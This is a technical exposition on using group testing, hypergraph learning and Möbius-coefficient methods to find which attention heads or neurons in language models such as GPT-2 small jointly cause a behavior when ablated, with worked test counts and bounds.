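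At low densities, with θ below about 0.41, the constant is 1/ln 2 for every t, so the threshold makes no difference. At higher densities, a threshold reduces the number of tests needed. Once the second term dominates, the reduction relative to classical testing is 24 percent for t = 2, 37 percent for t = 3, and 64 percent for t = 10. For t = 3, the pools are about four times as large as in classical testing, so each item joins about four times as many of them. This more than offsets the lower chance that a pool is pivotal for a given item, which is about a quarter, compared with half in classical testing.

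The advantage disappears if a fixed fraction of all items is responsible. Classical group testing can then test each item alone, which takes n tests. This doesn't work when t is 2 or more, because a single item never gives a positive result. Van der Hofstad and colleagues show that a large class of fixed designs with small pools then needs at least on the order of n log n tests. Their result excludes duplicated items, so it fits ablation.

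The proof of the constant is complete for t = 2. For larger t, constant-column designs with fewer tests provably fail, but the proof that this number is enough relies on an inequality checked only numerically, for t up to 1,000. The algorithm from Coja-Oghlan and colleagues reaches the same constant for every t without assuming this inequality. It arranges the items in a ring of compartments, uses extra tests on the first few, and then works around the ring, using the items it has already classified to interpret the next pools. A last step corrects the remaining errors.

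It is still unknown whether another kind of fixed design could need fewer tests. The classical proof for arbitrary designs relies on the fact that adding responsible items to a pool can only hide the others. With a threshold, an added item can also make the pool's result depend on another item, so the proof no longer holds. Tran and colleagues extended the lower bound to a wider class of designs, which makes it less likely that a better design exists.

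### Six heads among 144

For t = 3, half of the pools are positive when they contain 2.67 responsible heads on average. With six responsible heads among 144, such pools have 64 heads, compared with 17 for a classical search. The 2.67 figure comes from a Poisson approximation, which is slightly off for such small numbers. By exact count, 55 percent of pools of 64 heads are positive, and pools of 61 would split almost evenly. At either size, each test ablates more than 40 percent of all heads, which may destroy the behavior through general damage alone.

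The formula gives 27.5 tests for this example, below the counting bound of 34, so 144 heads are again too few for it to be accurate. The number of tests actually needed depends mostly on the decoder. Ruling out every head that appears in a negative pool no longer works, because a negative pool can contain two responsible heads. A simple alternative, used in the first stage of Coja-Oghlan and colleagues' algorithm, is to count how many of each item's pools are positive. With pools of 64 heads, on average 73 percent of a responsible head's pools are positive, compared with 54 percent of an irrelevant head's. By a normal approximation, it takes roughly 450 random pools to separate the two groups with a 90 percent chance of no mistakes.

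A decoder that checks every possible set of six heads needs far fewer tests. By a rough calculation, about 55 random pools leave only one set that fits all the outcomes at least nine times out of ten. A computer can check all 11 billion sets, and doing so is probably worthwhile when each ablation has to run on many prompts. This fixed design would need about as many tests as the adaptive search, but could run them all in parallel. Six neurons among 36,864 form about 3 × 10²⁴ possible sets, which is too many to check.

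The researcher has to know or estimate k to choose the pool size. One way is to test random pools of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 heads and find the size at which about half are positive. That is the right pool size, and if t is known, it also gives an estimate of k. *A tight lower bound on non-adaptive group testing estimation* (2023) proves that a fixed design needs at least on the order of log n tests to estimate k within a constant factor. It also notes that threshold tests can't give a good estimate if k is below the threshold, since every pool is then negative.

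### Unequal contributions

Heads seldom contribute equally. In PaliGemma 3B, for example, one head was dominant. If the contributions are additive, a pool is positive when the total contribution of the heads it removes reaches a threshold, which is a weighted threshold rule.

Suppose the six heads contribute 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each. The score is still 3 and the cut-off 1.75, so a positive pool has to remove more than 1.25. There are now nine minimal breaking sets: four pairs, four triples and one set of four. k and t no longer describe the rule, because removing the two strongest heads is enough to break the behavior, while removing the three weakest is not.

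Damaschke's two thresholds still apply, with l = 1 because no single head is enough and u = 4 because any four heads are enough. The gap g is 2, so a search can still guarantee a list that includes at most two irrelevant heads and misses at most two relevant ones. However, this guarantee depends on the weakest heads. Adding a seventh head that contributes 0.1 raises u to 5 and g to 3. Because k = 7 is then less than u + g = 8, the search can guarantee only that there are at most u − 1 = 4 errors of each kind.

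The guarantee is also pessimistic because it allows for arbitrary outcomes in the gap, whereas here the heads' contributions determine every outcome. Each of the six heads belongs to at least one minimal breaking set, so for each head, some negative pool becomes positive when the researcher adds that head. A long enough search can therefore identify all six.

The prefix search needs no change, since it assumes only that the test is monotone. Keeping known heads ablated also works, but the choice of heads determines how weak a contribution the search can detect. With the heads that contribute 1.0 and 0.2 ablated, the score is 1.8, and ablating any of the other four makes the test positive. With the heads that contribute 0.6 and 0.3 ablated, the score is 2.1, and the search misses the head that contributes 0.2. Starting with a score closer to the cut-off lets the search find weaker heads, but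 irrelevant heads whose ablation happens to lower the score slightly will then also test positive.

The exact constant doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that all responsible items are interchangeable. Counting positive pools still gives a useful ranking, since heads with larger contributions tend to rank higher, but distinguishing weak heads from irrelevant ones takes many more pools.

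A behavior may also depend on several groups of heads, each with its own threshold. For instance, it might fail when a pool contains two of three heads in one group or three of five in another. *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2019) calls this generalized complex group testing and gives a fixed design that recovers all the groups. With a single group, it is ordinary threshold testing. If the behavior fails only when a pool contains every member of at least one group, the groups are the minimal breaking sets, and the problem is complex group testing.

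## Complex designs, for several separate joint causes

A behavior can have several separate joint causes. Suppose that a task needs three functions and that GPT-2 small has a different pair of interchangeable heads for each one: {5, 40}, {62, 63} and {90, 131}. Ablating both heads of any pair removes the behavior, but ablating one head at a time has no visible effect. The prefix search would return one of the pairs, while a complex design has to return all three and no other sets.

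### One problem with three names

In complex group testing, there are at most s minimal breaking sets, each with at most r members, and a pool is positive exactly when it contains every member of at least one set. In the example, s = 3 and r = 2. Torney introduced the problem for use in molecular biology (Bshouty, *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, 2017). Computer scientists study the same problem under two other names.

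*Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (Angluin and Chen, 2006) describes the problem in terms of chemicals. Some groups of chemicals react, and a chemist who mixes several chemicals in one test tube sees only whether anything reacts. The chemicals are the vertices of a hypergraph, a network whose edges can join more than two points, and each reactive group is an edge. Mixing a selection of chemicals is an edge-detecting query.

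The third name comes from logic. Let x₅ be true when the researcher ablates head 5, and likewise for the other heads. The behavior then disappears exactly when the formula

(x₅ and x₄₀) or (x₆₂ and x₆₃) or (x₉₀ and x₁₃₁)

is true. Such an "or" of "and" terms, without any "not", is a monotone formula in disjunctive normal form, or monotone DNF. A membership query sets each variable to true or false and returns the value of the formula.

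| Ablation | Hypergraph | Monotone DNF |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Vertex | Variable |
| Minimal breaking set | Edge | Term |
| Test of a pool | Edge-detecting query | Membership query |
| s | Number of edges | Number of terms |
| r | Size of the largest edge | Length of the longest term |

The translation is exact, so any bound on the number of queries is also a bound on the number of ablation tests. None of the three versions allows one set to contain another. *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2015) gives the example of {1} and {1, 2}. Every pool that contains the pair also contains item 1, so no test can show whether the pair is on the list as well.

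### Striking out false candidates

In classical group testing, a negative pool clears every item in it. In complex group testing, a negative pool clears every *set* of items in it, because none of these sets can be a breaking set. This gives a simple way to read a fixed design:

1. List every set of at most r components.
2. Strike out each set that lies inside a negative pool.
3. From what remains, drop every set that contains a smaller remaining set.

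If all outcomes are correct, step 2 keeps every true set, but step 3 drops a true set if a smaller candidate inside it also remains. Step 2 removes a false candidate only if some pool contains the whole candidate and no complete true set. The design therefore needs such a pool for every false candidate that doesn't contain a true set.

Random pools can do this. In the example with three pairs, if each of the 144 heads joins each pool with probability 1/2, a pool contains both heads of a given false pair with probability 1/4. If the false pair shares no head with the true pairs, each true pair independently has at least one head missing from the pool with probability 3/4, so the pool clears the false pair with probability 1/4 × (3/4)³ ≈ 0.105.

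A false pair that shares a head with a true pair, such as {5, 7}, is harder to clear. To clear it, a pool that contains both heads must leave out head 40, the true partner of head 5, which happens only half the time. For a false pair like {5, 62}, the pool must leave out the true partner of each head.

| Kind of false pair | Number | Chance that one pool clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares no head with a true pair | 9,453 | 1/4 × (3/4)³ = 0.105 |
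| Shares one head with a true pair | 828 | 1/4 × 1/2 × (3/4)² = 0.070 |
| Takes its heads from two true pairs | 12 | 1/4 × (1/2)² × 3/4 = 0.047 |

After 170 pools, the expected number of false pairs still on the list is 0.007, so the chance that none remain is above 99 percent. Testing every pair separately would take 10,296 tests. The advantage grows with the size of the network. About 240 pools are enough to find three pairs among the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, compared with 680 million separate tests.

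However, each of these pools ablates half the network. For heads, an inclusion probability of 0.4 reduces the average pool from 72 heads to 58 and still takes only about 170 pools. Even smaller pools take more tests, about 220 with 43 heads each or about 400 with 29. The method is also sensitive to errors, because a single false negative can rule out a true pair.

The search takes more pools when the true pairs share a head. Suppose the three true pairs are {5, 40}, {5, 63} and {5, 131}. To clear {5, 7}, a pool has to contain heads 5 and 7 and leave out 40, 63 and 131, which has a probability of 1/32 when each head joins with probability 1/2. Clearing all 140 false pairs of this kind with 99 percent probability takes about 300 pools, compared with 170 when the true pairs don't overlap.

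### Designs that work for every arrangement

Some designs guarantee the right answer however the true sets overlap. If a false candidate T contains no true set, each true set has at least one member outside T. A pool can therefore include all of T but no complete true set by leaving out one such member per true set, which is at most s components. A design therefore works if, for any r components and any s others, some pool contains all of the r and none of the s. A collection of pools with this property is called a cover-free family.

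For s = 3 and r = 2, a pool that includes each head with probability 0.4 has a 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.035 chance of including two given heads and excluding three given others. There are 4.8 billion ways to choose the two heads and three others from 144. With about 640 random pools, the expected number of choices without a suitable pool drops below one, so some set of 640 pools must cover them all. At least with this method, guaranteeing success for all arrangements therefore takes nearly four times as many tests as a 99 percent chance of success with disjoint pairs.

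Every fixed design with such a guarantee must meet a requirement of this kind. Bshouty proves this by comparing pairs of possible answers. With s = 3 and r = 2, suppose the true sets are either {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, or only {3} and {4}. The two possibilities give different outcomes only for a pool that contains heads 1 and 2 but neither 3 nor 4. Since the numbering is arbitrary, the design needs such a pool for any choice of four heads. Comparing {1, 2}, {3} and {4} with {1}, {3} and {4} shows in the same way that some pool must contain head 1 but not the other three.

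The resulting lower bound is on the order of N(s,r) log n tests, where

N(s,r) = (s + r) / log C(s + r, r) · C(s + r, r).

Known designs nearly reach it. With logarithms to base 2, N is about 15 for three pairs, 131 for ten pairs and 3,900 for ten sets of five. When r is fixed, the number of tests grows roughly as s^(r+1), which is s^3 for pairs. So a fixed design with a full guarantee is realistic only for a few small sets.

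Reading the results can also take too long, because the simple decoder lists every possible set of r components. The 680 million pairs of neurons are manageable, but there are about 8 trillion triples. Abasi and colleagues (2015) avoid the list by testing pools within pools. Suppose that an outer pool contains exactly one true set. The researcher tests parts of this pool, chosen using a cover-free family so that for any r components and any one other, some part contains all r but not the other. The members of the true set are the components that occur in every positive part. A second cover-free family provides such an outer pool for each true set. With a further step to reduce the number of tests, the method uses almost as few as the lower bound, and its running time no longer grows with the number of possible sets.

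### Finding the sets one after another

The counting bound for three pairs among 144 heads is 38 tests, far below the 170 tests that the random design needs. An adaptive search can come much closer to the bound.

To look for a second set, the researcher leaves one member of the first running and ablates everything else, as described for the prefix search. *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2014) extends this to any number of known sets. The researcher leaves one member of each known set running and ablates all other components. If the result is positive, the ablated components contain a new set, and a search among them finds it. If it is negative, the researcher tries another choice of members.

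Trying every choice can't miss a new set, because a new set never contains all of a known set and so lacks at least one member of each. When the researcher leaves exactly those missing members running, the pool still contains the whole new set.

In the example, the first prefix search finds a pair, say {5, 40}. Leaving head 5 running and ablating the other 143 heads gives a positive result, and a second search finds another pair. One more test and one more search find the third. The three pairs give eight ways to leave one head of each pair running, and all eight tests are negative, which proves that the list is complete. With the prefix search, the procedure takes at most 65 tests.

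Each set found multiplies the number of choices by the set's size. Ten known pairs allow 1,024 choices, and five known sets of ten members allow 100,000. Abasi and colleagues reduce this number by using a cover-free family on only the components of the known sets, while ablating all other components. The known sets contain at most rs components, so the size of the family doesn't depend on n.

When there are many small sets, the search separately handles the heads that occur in many known sets. It guesses which of these heads belong to the new set, ablates them, and leaves the other frequent heads running. The less frequent heads each occur in only a few known sets, so the rest of the new set overlaps with only a few known sets.

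The table gives the lower bounds and the numbers of tests that their randomized methods need, up to constant factors.

| Case | At least | Randomized method |
|---|---|---|
| r ≤ s | rs log n + (2s/r)^(r/2) | rs log n + √r · (3e)^r · s^(r/2+1) · log s |
| r > s | rs log n + (r/s)^(s−1) | rs log n + log r · √s · e^s · (r/s + 1)^s |

The term rs log n is the counting bound, because the sets have up to rs members in total and naming each one takes about log₂ n bits. The other term is exponential, and no adaptive method can avoid it in the worst case. This lower bound comes from Angluin and Chen (2004), *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge*, for r ≤ s, and Abasi and colleagues proved it for r > s.

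### How some sets hide another

The exponential term arises because small sets can make nearly every useful pool positive. For example, if there are three groups of four heads, and ablating any two heads from the same group removes the behavior, there are 18 breaking pairs. If there is also one breaking triple, with one head from each group, it could be any of 4³ = 64 triples.

A pool with two heads from the same group is positive whether or not it contains the triple. A pool that can detect the triple therefore has at most one head from each group, so each test can check only one of the 64 possible triples. Even a researcher who already knows all 18 pairs needs 63 tests in the worst case. A test that returned the *number* of complete sets would reveal the triple's existence at once.

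The number of tests rises quickly with larger groups. Only 30 heads, arranged in six groups of five, have 60 breaking pairs, and a set of six hidden by those pairs could be any of 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets.

Large sets can hide another set too. Suppose that {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8} are known breaking sets, and that a third consists of three heads from each, for example {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7}. A pool reveals this third set only if it includes those six heads and leaves out heads 4 and 8, because adding either one would complete a known set. There are 16 possible pairs to leave out, one head from each known set, and each test can check only one pair. With five known sets of ten heads and a hidden set containing nine from each, or 45 in total, there would be 100,000 possibilities.

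If every joint cause is a pair, the problem disappears because the exponential term is only s. Angluin and Chen's method for pairs needs on the order of s log n tests. Abasi and Bshouty (2019), in *On Learning Graphs with Edge-Detecting Queries*, note that this method takes four rounds if the researcher knows the number of pairs. If not, it takes five rounds and slightly more tests.

Angluin and Chen (2006) identify differences in set size as the main obstacle. If there are s sets with exactly r members each, a randomized search takes on the order of 2^(4r) · s tests, times a factor that depends on r and log n. For a fixed r, the number of tests is then proportional to s. If the largest set has Δ more members than the smallest, the number of tests grows as s^(1+Δ/2) instead, and no method can achieve slower growth with s.

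Minimal breaking sets can differ in size when heads contribute unequally. The six unequal heads considered for threshold testing had minimal breaking sets of two, three and four heads. That example is far from the worst case, because a search can try all 64 subsets of six heads. It seems unlikely that a trained network contains dozens of pairs arranged to hide one larger set, but the general bounds must cover that case.

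### Why the exponential term can seem to vanish

D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016) proved in *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* that an adaptive search needs only about rs log₂ n tests in the worst case, without an exponential term. Their result holds r and s fixed while n grows without limit, so it does not contradict the lower bounds above.

Their search repeats three steps. A binary search finds one new component that belongs to some breaking set. The researcher then tests all sets of up to r components among those found so far. Finally, with every component outside the known sets ablated, the researcher tries different ways of leaving members of the known sets running, in search of a pool that contains a new set. The total is at most

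rs · (log₂ n + F₁ + F₂ + 1),

where F₁ and F₂ count the tests in the second and third steps. They depend on r and s but not on n. The exponential cost is therefore still there, inside F₁ and F₂, and becomes negligible only when n is large enough.

For the 60 pairs that hide a set of six, r = 6 and s = 61, so the term rs log₂ n is about 2,600 for 144 heads. Finding the hidden set can require 15,624 tests, a number the logarithmic term would reach only in a network with about seven trillion components. For the three pairs in the first example, rs log₂ n is 43, and the adaptive search described above takes at most 65 tests. The formula therefore estimates the number of tests fairly well for a few small sets, but poorly for many sets of mixed sizes.

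D'yachkov and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough for almost all families of s sets, again with about rs log₂ n tests. When n is very large, randomly placed sets almost never overlap. The first round repeatedly divides the components at random into s groups until every group in one division is positive and therefore contains exactly one set. The second round searches each group separately with a classical design.

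For 144 heads, the first round takes the most tests. A random division puts each of the three pairs intact into a different group with a probability of only 6/3⁶, or 0.8 percent, so finding a division that works takes about 120 attempts on average, or 365 tests. This number doesn't grow with n, so it disappears from the asymptotic formula, but it is more than double the 170 tests in the one-round random design.

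### Disjoint causes

The worst cases arise only when sets overlap. Mathematicians call a family of sets in which no two share a component a hypermatching. It would describe a behavior that needs several functions, each with its own group of interchangeable heads.

Disjoint sets are easy to find one after another. After finding a set, the researcher keeps all its members running, since no other set uses them, and repeats the prefix search on the remaining components. If ten functions each have a different pair of interchangeable heads, this takes at most 191 tests for 144 heads. The general method, which leaves one member of each set running, would take up to 1,024 tests just to confirm that the list is complete.

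However, most of these tests can't start until the previous result is known. Balkanski and colleagues give a method that, with high probability, finds all the sets, whatever their size. It takes on the order of log³ n rounds and n log⁵ n tests. The method draws random pools, with an inclusion probability chosen for sets of a certain size, so that each set of that size is the only complete set in at least one pool. FindEdgeAdaptive then extracts the set from that pool. Later phases find larger sets. Another version reduces the rounds to on the order of log n but increases the tests to n² log³ n.

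They also prove that some dependence on earlier results is unavoidable. If the number of tests grows only polynomially with n, the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to log log n. To see why a single round is difficult, suppose that 20 disjoint pairs and one set of 20 heads all break the behavior. A random pool reveals the large set only if it contains all 20 of those heads and no complete pair. Even with the best inclusion probability, this happens about once in 200 million pools. A search with several rounds can find the pairs first, leave them running, and then find the large set easily.

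These asymptotic results matter little at the size of GPT-2 small. For 144 heads, n log⁵ n is about 2.7 million, even before any constant factor, so running prefix searches one after another is much better. Balkanski and colleagues' method is meant for problems with far more components and far larger sets, where waiting for thousands of results in sequence would be impractical.

A small amount of overlap is also manageable in theory. Balkanski and colleagues show that if each component belongs to at most D sets, with D ≥ 2, and the largest set is at most ρ times the size of the smallest, one round of about (2n)^(ρD+1) log² n tests is enough. For pairs of heads with D = 2, this is over a billion tests, far more than the 10,296 needed to try every pair. The bound is useful only when the sets are too large for the candidates to be listed. For sets of equal size r, Angluin and Chen (2004) give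 a one-round design that uses on the order of Dn log n tests, if D is small enough for the given n and r.

### One member from each of several groups

Some families have many overlapping sets but a short description. *Concomitant Group Testing* (Bui and Scarlett, 2023) studies tests that are positive when a pool contains at least one member of each of several disjoint groups. If one group has three heads and another has eight, there are 24 minimal breaking sets, each a pair with one head from each group. Listing the eleven heads by group is much shorter than listing the 24 pairs.

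In a network, this pattern would arise if, for example, either of two routes could produce the behavior and each route needed all its heads. Ablating one head disables its route but leaves the other intact, while ablating one head from each route removes the behavior. The groups are therefore the minimal sufficient sets, whereas in a hypermatching they are the minimal breaking sets.

An adaptive search can use the structure directly. For routes of three and eight heads:

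1. The prefix search finds one breaking pair {a, b}, with a on one route and b on the other. This takes at most 19 tests.
2. With a ablated throughout, any further head from b's route makes a pool positive. Classical binary splitting finds the rest of that route.
3. With b ablated throughout instead, the same method finds the rest of a's route.

The total is at most 102 tests, compared with a counting bound of 61.

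Bui and Scarlett give bounds for two groups whose sizes are s₁ and s₂, where s_max is the larger and s_min the smaller:

| Rounds | Errors | Order of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Up to log₂ n | None | s₁ log(n/s₁) + s₂ log(n/s₂) |
| One | None | s_max³ log(n/s_max) |
| One | Small probability | (s_max²/s_min) log n |
| Two | Small probability | s_max log n |
| Three | Small probability | s_max log(n/s_max) |

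The fully adaptive method matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, except that it needs about m² log n additional tests for m groups. The saving over a general complex design is large. With groups of three and eight, the main factor in a one-round design without errors is 8³ = 512. A general design, which treats the 24 pairs as unrelated sets, has a main factor of 24³ = 13,824, reduced only by a logarithmic factor. The randomized methods assume that the researcher knows the group sizes to within a constant factor.

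### Randomly placed sets

A third way to avoid the worst case is to assume that the sets are random. In Austhof and colleagues' model, every possible triple of components is a breaking set with the same small probability, independently of the others. If M is the expected number of breaking triples, a single round with on the order of M log n tests finds all of them with high probability, whereas a fixed design that works for every arrangement needs close to s⁴ log n tests. Fewer tests suffice because random triples seldom concentrate on the same few components, so a pool can usually avoid all of them without leaving out a particular head for each one.

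*Learning Erdős-Rényi Random Graphs via Edge Detecting Queries* (Li, Fresacher and Scarlett, 2019) had given the same kind of result for pairs, including explicit constant factors close to the optimum.

Recent work has concentrated on reading the results faster. The simple decoder checks every triple, which takes time proportional to at least n³. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) keeps the number of tests at the order of M log n but divides the components into ever smaller blocks, by thirds. Its decoder starts with triples of large blocks and discards every triple whose blocks all lie in a negative pool. It then divides the surviving blocks and repeats until each block is a single component. The running time is about M^(5/3) log n, with an additional factor of log² M when the triples are fewer. This is faster than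 checking every triple if M grows more slowly than n^1.8. A computer can check all 487,344 triples of 144 heads in moments, so the improvement matters only for larger collections, such as neurons.

### Which structure fits backup heads

Randomly placed sets are the least plausible model of joint causes. Twenty random triples among 144 heads would involve about 50 different heads. In the earlier threshold example, any three of six equal heads form a joint cause, so the 20 triples involve only six heads. Real joint causes look more like the threshold example. On the Lion King question in Qwen, Yavuz found four minimal sets that all contained the same two neurons, and independently chosen sets would rarely overlap so much.

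The measurements for the John and Mary sentence don't support treating primary heads and backups as the two groups in a concomitant pattern. The pattern would require the behavior to survive ablating all three primaries but disappear after ablating any one primary and any one backup. But judging by the average losses in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablating one primary and one backup lowers the margin only about half as much as ablating all three primaries. No cut-off can count the smaller loss as positive and the larger one as negative. Concomitant designs would suit a behavior with two complete, independent routes, but none of the studies of backup heads described here has demonstrated one.

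Disjoint causes are more plausible between functions than within one. Since substitutes almost always have the same function, a behavior that needs several functions probably has a separate group of substitutes for each, and the groups may share few heads. Within a group, each primary head is unlikely to have its own private backup. Ablating one primary identified the backups about as well as ablating all three, which suggests that the primaries share backups. The gradual losses also suggest a threshold within each group rather than fixed pairs.

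The evidence for disjoint sets is weaker for neurons. For 11 of Yavuz's 28 questions, every pair of minimal sets overlapped, and some sets may have overlapped for the other 17 too.

A researcher who has found a breaking pair {a, b} can check which structure applies before trying to list every set. To find all of a's partners, the researcher keeps a ablated and ablates each of the other heads in turn, then does the same for b. This takes at most 284 tests on GPT-2 small. If a and b have no other partners, the pair may be one of several disjoint causes, and it makes sense to leave both heads running and search again. If a has another partner c and b has another partner d, two more tests distinguish the remaining patterns. Ablating b and c together removes the behavior under a threshold of two but not under the concomitant pattern, where ablating c and d removes it.

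## Designs that use the measured size of the effect

An ablation returns a number, but every design described so far uses only whether that number is below the cut-off. Suppose that three of the 144 heads each add 1 to the score and no other head matters. Ablating a pool then lowers the score by the number of these heads it contains, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. With four possible outcomes per test instead of two, the counting bound falls from 19 tests to 10.

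Soleymani and Javidi (2025), in *Learning to Ask*, study this problem under the name quantitative group testing. Their method saves tests by subtraction. If ablating a group of heads lowers the score by 2 and ablating its first half lowers it by 1, the second half must account for the other 1 and doesn't need its own test. In theory, adaptive testing could halve the number of tests that a fixed design needs. Soleymani and Javidi trained a transformer to choose which groups to test, and it was the first adaptive method to go below the bound for fixed designs.

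The idea extends from single items to sets. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (Kim, 2012) defines an additive query on a weighted graph, in which the researcher chooses some of the points and learns the total weight of the edges between them. An ablation is such a query if each joint cause lowers the score by its own amount and these amounts add up.

### The Möbius expansion

Let e(S) be the loss from ablating S, meaning the intact model's score minus v(S). The Möbius expansion writes this loss as a sum of one coefficient for every non-empty subset T of S:

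e(S) = sum of a(T) over all T inside S.

The coefficient of a single head is the loss from ablating it alone. The coefficient of a pair is the loss from ablating both heads minus the two single losses. In general,

a(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |A|) · e(A) over all A inside T,

where |T| is the number of heads in T. These coefficients are the interactions that *Conditional Co-Ablation* adds up without measuring them one by one. Every function of n components has such an expansion, though it may need all 2^n − 1 coefficients.

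For example, suppose ablating head A lowers performance by 0.1, ablating head B lowers it by 0.1, and ablating both lowers it by 2.2. The coefficients are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 2.0 for the pair. The single ablations account for only 0.2 of the 2.2 drop because the heads are largely redundant.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports losses of the same form for the John and Mary sentence. If we treat the three primary heads as one unit and the eight backups as another, their coefficients are 0.28 and 0.30, and the coefficient of the pair is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. More than half of the joint loss therefore comes from interaction between the two groups. The interactions within each group are slightly negative, totaling −0.02 for the primaries and −0.07 for the backups.

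### How coefficients differ from breaking sets

The number of non-zero coefficients, s, and the number of heads in the largest set with a non-zero coefficient, d, determine how many tests it takes to find the coefficients. Neither number depends on a cut-off. The name s comes from the literature and is also the letter for the number of minimal breaking sets in yes-or-no testing.

A behavior can have many more minimal breaking sets than non-zero coefficients. When six heads each contribute 0.5 to a total score of 3, a cut-off of 1.75 gives 20 minimal breaking sets of three heads each, but the effects are purely additive, so there are only six non-zero coefficients and d is 1. A head with a small effect also has its own coefficient even if it belongs to no minimal breaking set. Once the researcher knows all the coefficients, they can calculate the score for any pool, and so find the minimal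 breaking sets at any cut-off, without running the model again.

### Finding the coefficients with group testing

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats each set of heads with a non-zero coefficient as the hidden set T in a classical group testing problem. Each test checks whether T shares any head with a group H.

To answer it, the researcher leaves H running and ablates everything else. The loss is the sum of the coefficients of all sets that avoid H. Subtracting this from the loss when everything is ablated gives the sum for all sets that share a head with H. One test therefore splits the sets into two bins and gives the total for each. The search continues as follows:

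1. If a bin's total is zero, drop the bin.
2. If only one set is consistent with the answers that define the bin, record the set. Its coefficient is the bin's total.
3. Otherwise, choose another group H and split the bin again, handling the sets that avoid H first.

After the first split, a reading can also include sets from other bins. The fixed order ensures that the search has already found these sets, so the researcher can subtract their coefficients.

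Suppose that among eight heads, numbered 0 to 7, ablating head 6 lowers the score by 0.5. Ablating heads 2 and 5 together lowers it by 2, but ablating either alone does nothing. The researcher knows only that no interaction involves more than two heads.

| Test | Heads ablated | Loss | Loss minus known coefficients | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | All coefficients total 2.5 |
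| 2 | 4–7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Sets that avoid 0–3 total 0.5, all others 2.0 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Within 4–7, drop sets with 4 or 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | Within 6–7, only sets with 6 remain |
| 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Record {6} with 0.5 |
| 6 | 2–7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Drop other sets with 0 or 1 |
| 7 | 3–7 | 0.5 | 0 | Only sets with 2 remain |
| 8 | 2, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0 | The other member is 3, 4 or 5 |
| 9 | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | Record {2, 5} with 2.0 |

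Tests 6 to 9 all ablate head 6 along with the heads of interest, so the researcher subtracts head 6's effect of 0.5 from each reading. The search takes nine tests, while ablating each head alone and every pair would take 36.

### The number of tests

This fully adaptive method needs on the order of sd log(n/d) tests. Binary splitting identifies a set of at most d heads in about d log(n/d) steps, and at each step at most s bins have a non-zero total, each of which takes one test. For the three pairs among 144 heads from the discussion of complex designs, the method needs at most 49 tests if each pair lowers the score by its own amount, while the yes-or-no search takes up to 65. An earlier adaptive method, from *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020), splits on one component at a time and doesn't use the sets' small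 size. Its bound for the same problem is 430 tests.

The tests in the fully adaptive method have to run one after another. Erginbas and colleagues' partially adaptive version fixes all the groups in advance and splits every remaining bin with the same group in each round. With two groups H₁ and H₂, for example, four tests are enough to separate four bins:

- Ablating everything outside both groups gives the total for sets that avoid both.
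- Ablating everything outside H₁ adds the sets that avoid H₁ but share a head with H₂.
- Ablating everything outside H₂ adds the sets that avoid H₂ but share a head with H₁.
- Ablating everything adds the sets that share a head with each group.

Subtracting in this order gives each bin's total, and the same procedure works for any number of groups. The groups form a cover-free family for one head against any d others, which guarantees that the final answers identify every set of up to d heads. This version needs on the order of sd² log(n/d) tests in d² log(n/d) rounds. A behavior with more interactions (larger s) takes more tests per round but no more rounds. A hybrid of the two methods takes on the order of sd log n tests in d log n + sd rounds.

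The fully adaptive method is close to the best possible. Erginbas and colleagues prove that any deterministic method needs at least on the order of

sd log(n/d) / log s

tests in the worst case. Naming s sets of up to d heads takes about sd log(n/d) bits. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to s, a reading can't exceed s², so it supplies at most about 2 log s bits. For sets of bounded size, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2010), in *Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs*, had already proved that some fixed design needs only on the order of s log n / log s additive queries, which is optimal. However, Erginbas and colleagues point out that many of the optimal results in this field prove only that suitable pools exist, without an efficient way to find them or to interpret the outcomes.

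### Why the exponential term disappears

Yes-or-no testing has an exponential term because known breaking sets can hide another one. With additive readings, the researcher can subtract the loss due to the known sets from a pool's total loss and see what remains.

In the earlier example with three groups of four heads, 18 breaking pairs hide a triple, and a researcher who knows all the pairs may still need 63 yes-or-no tests to find it. Suppose instead that the researcher measures the score, and that each pair and the triple lower it by 1. Ablating all twelve heads then lowers the score by 19, which is 1 more than the pairs explain. If two heads of one group are left running, the unexplained loss stays at 1 when the triple's member is among the group's two ablated heads and falls to 0 when it is among the two running heads. Two such tests per group, or six in total, locate the triple. For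 the set of six hidden by 60 pairs, this method needs at most 18 tests, compared with up to 15,624 yes-or-no tests.

Erginbas and colleagues tested the fully adaptive method on hypergraphs taken from digital circuits and metabolic networks. The largest circuit has 3,719 logic gates and inputs and 3,611 wires, each connecting up to 16 of them. In the metabolic networks, a single reaction can involve more than 300 compounds. These experiments used exact readings, and none involved a neural network.

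### A fixed design for interactions in random places

An earlier paper, *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024), describes a design whose tests can all run in parallel. It starts with a few groups of components and tests every combination of groups, which gives the total of the coefficients in each bin. It does this three times, with different groups each time. Some bins then contain exactly one non-zero coefficient.

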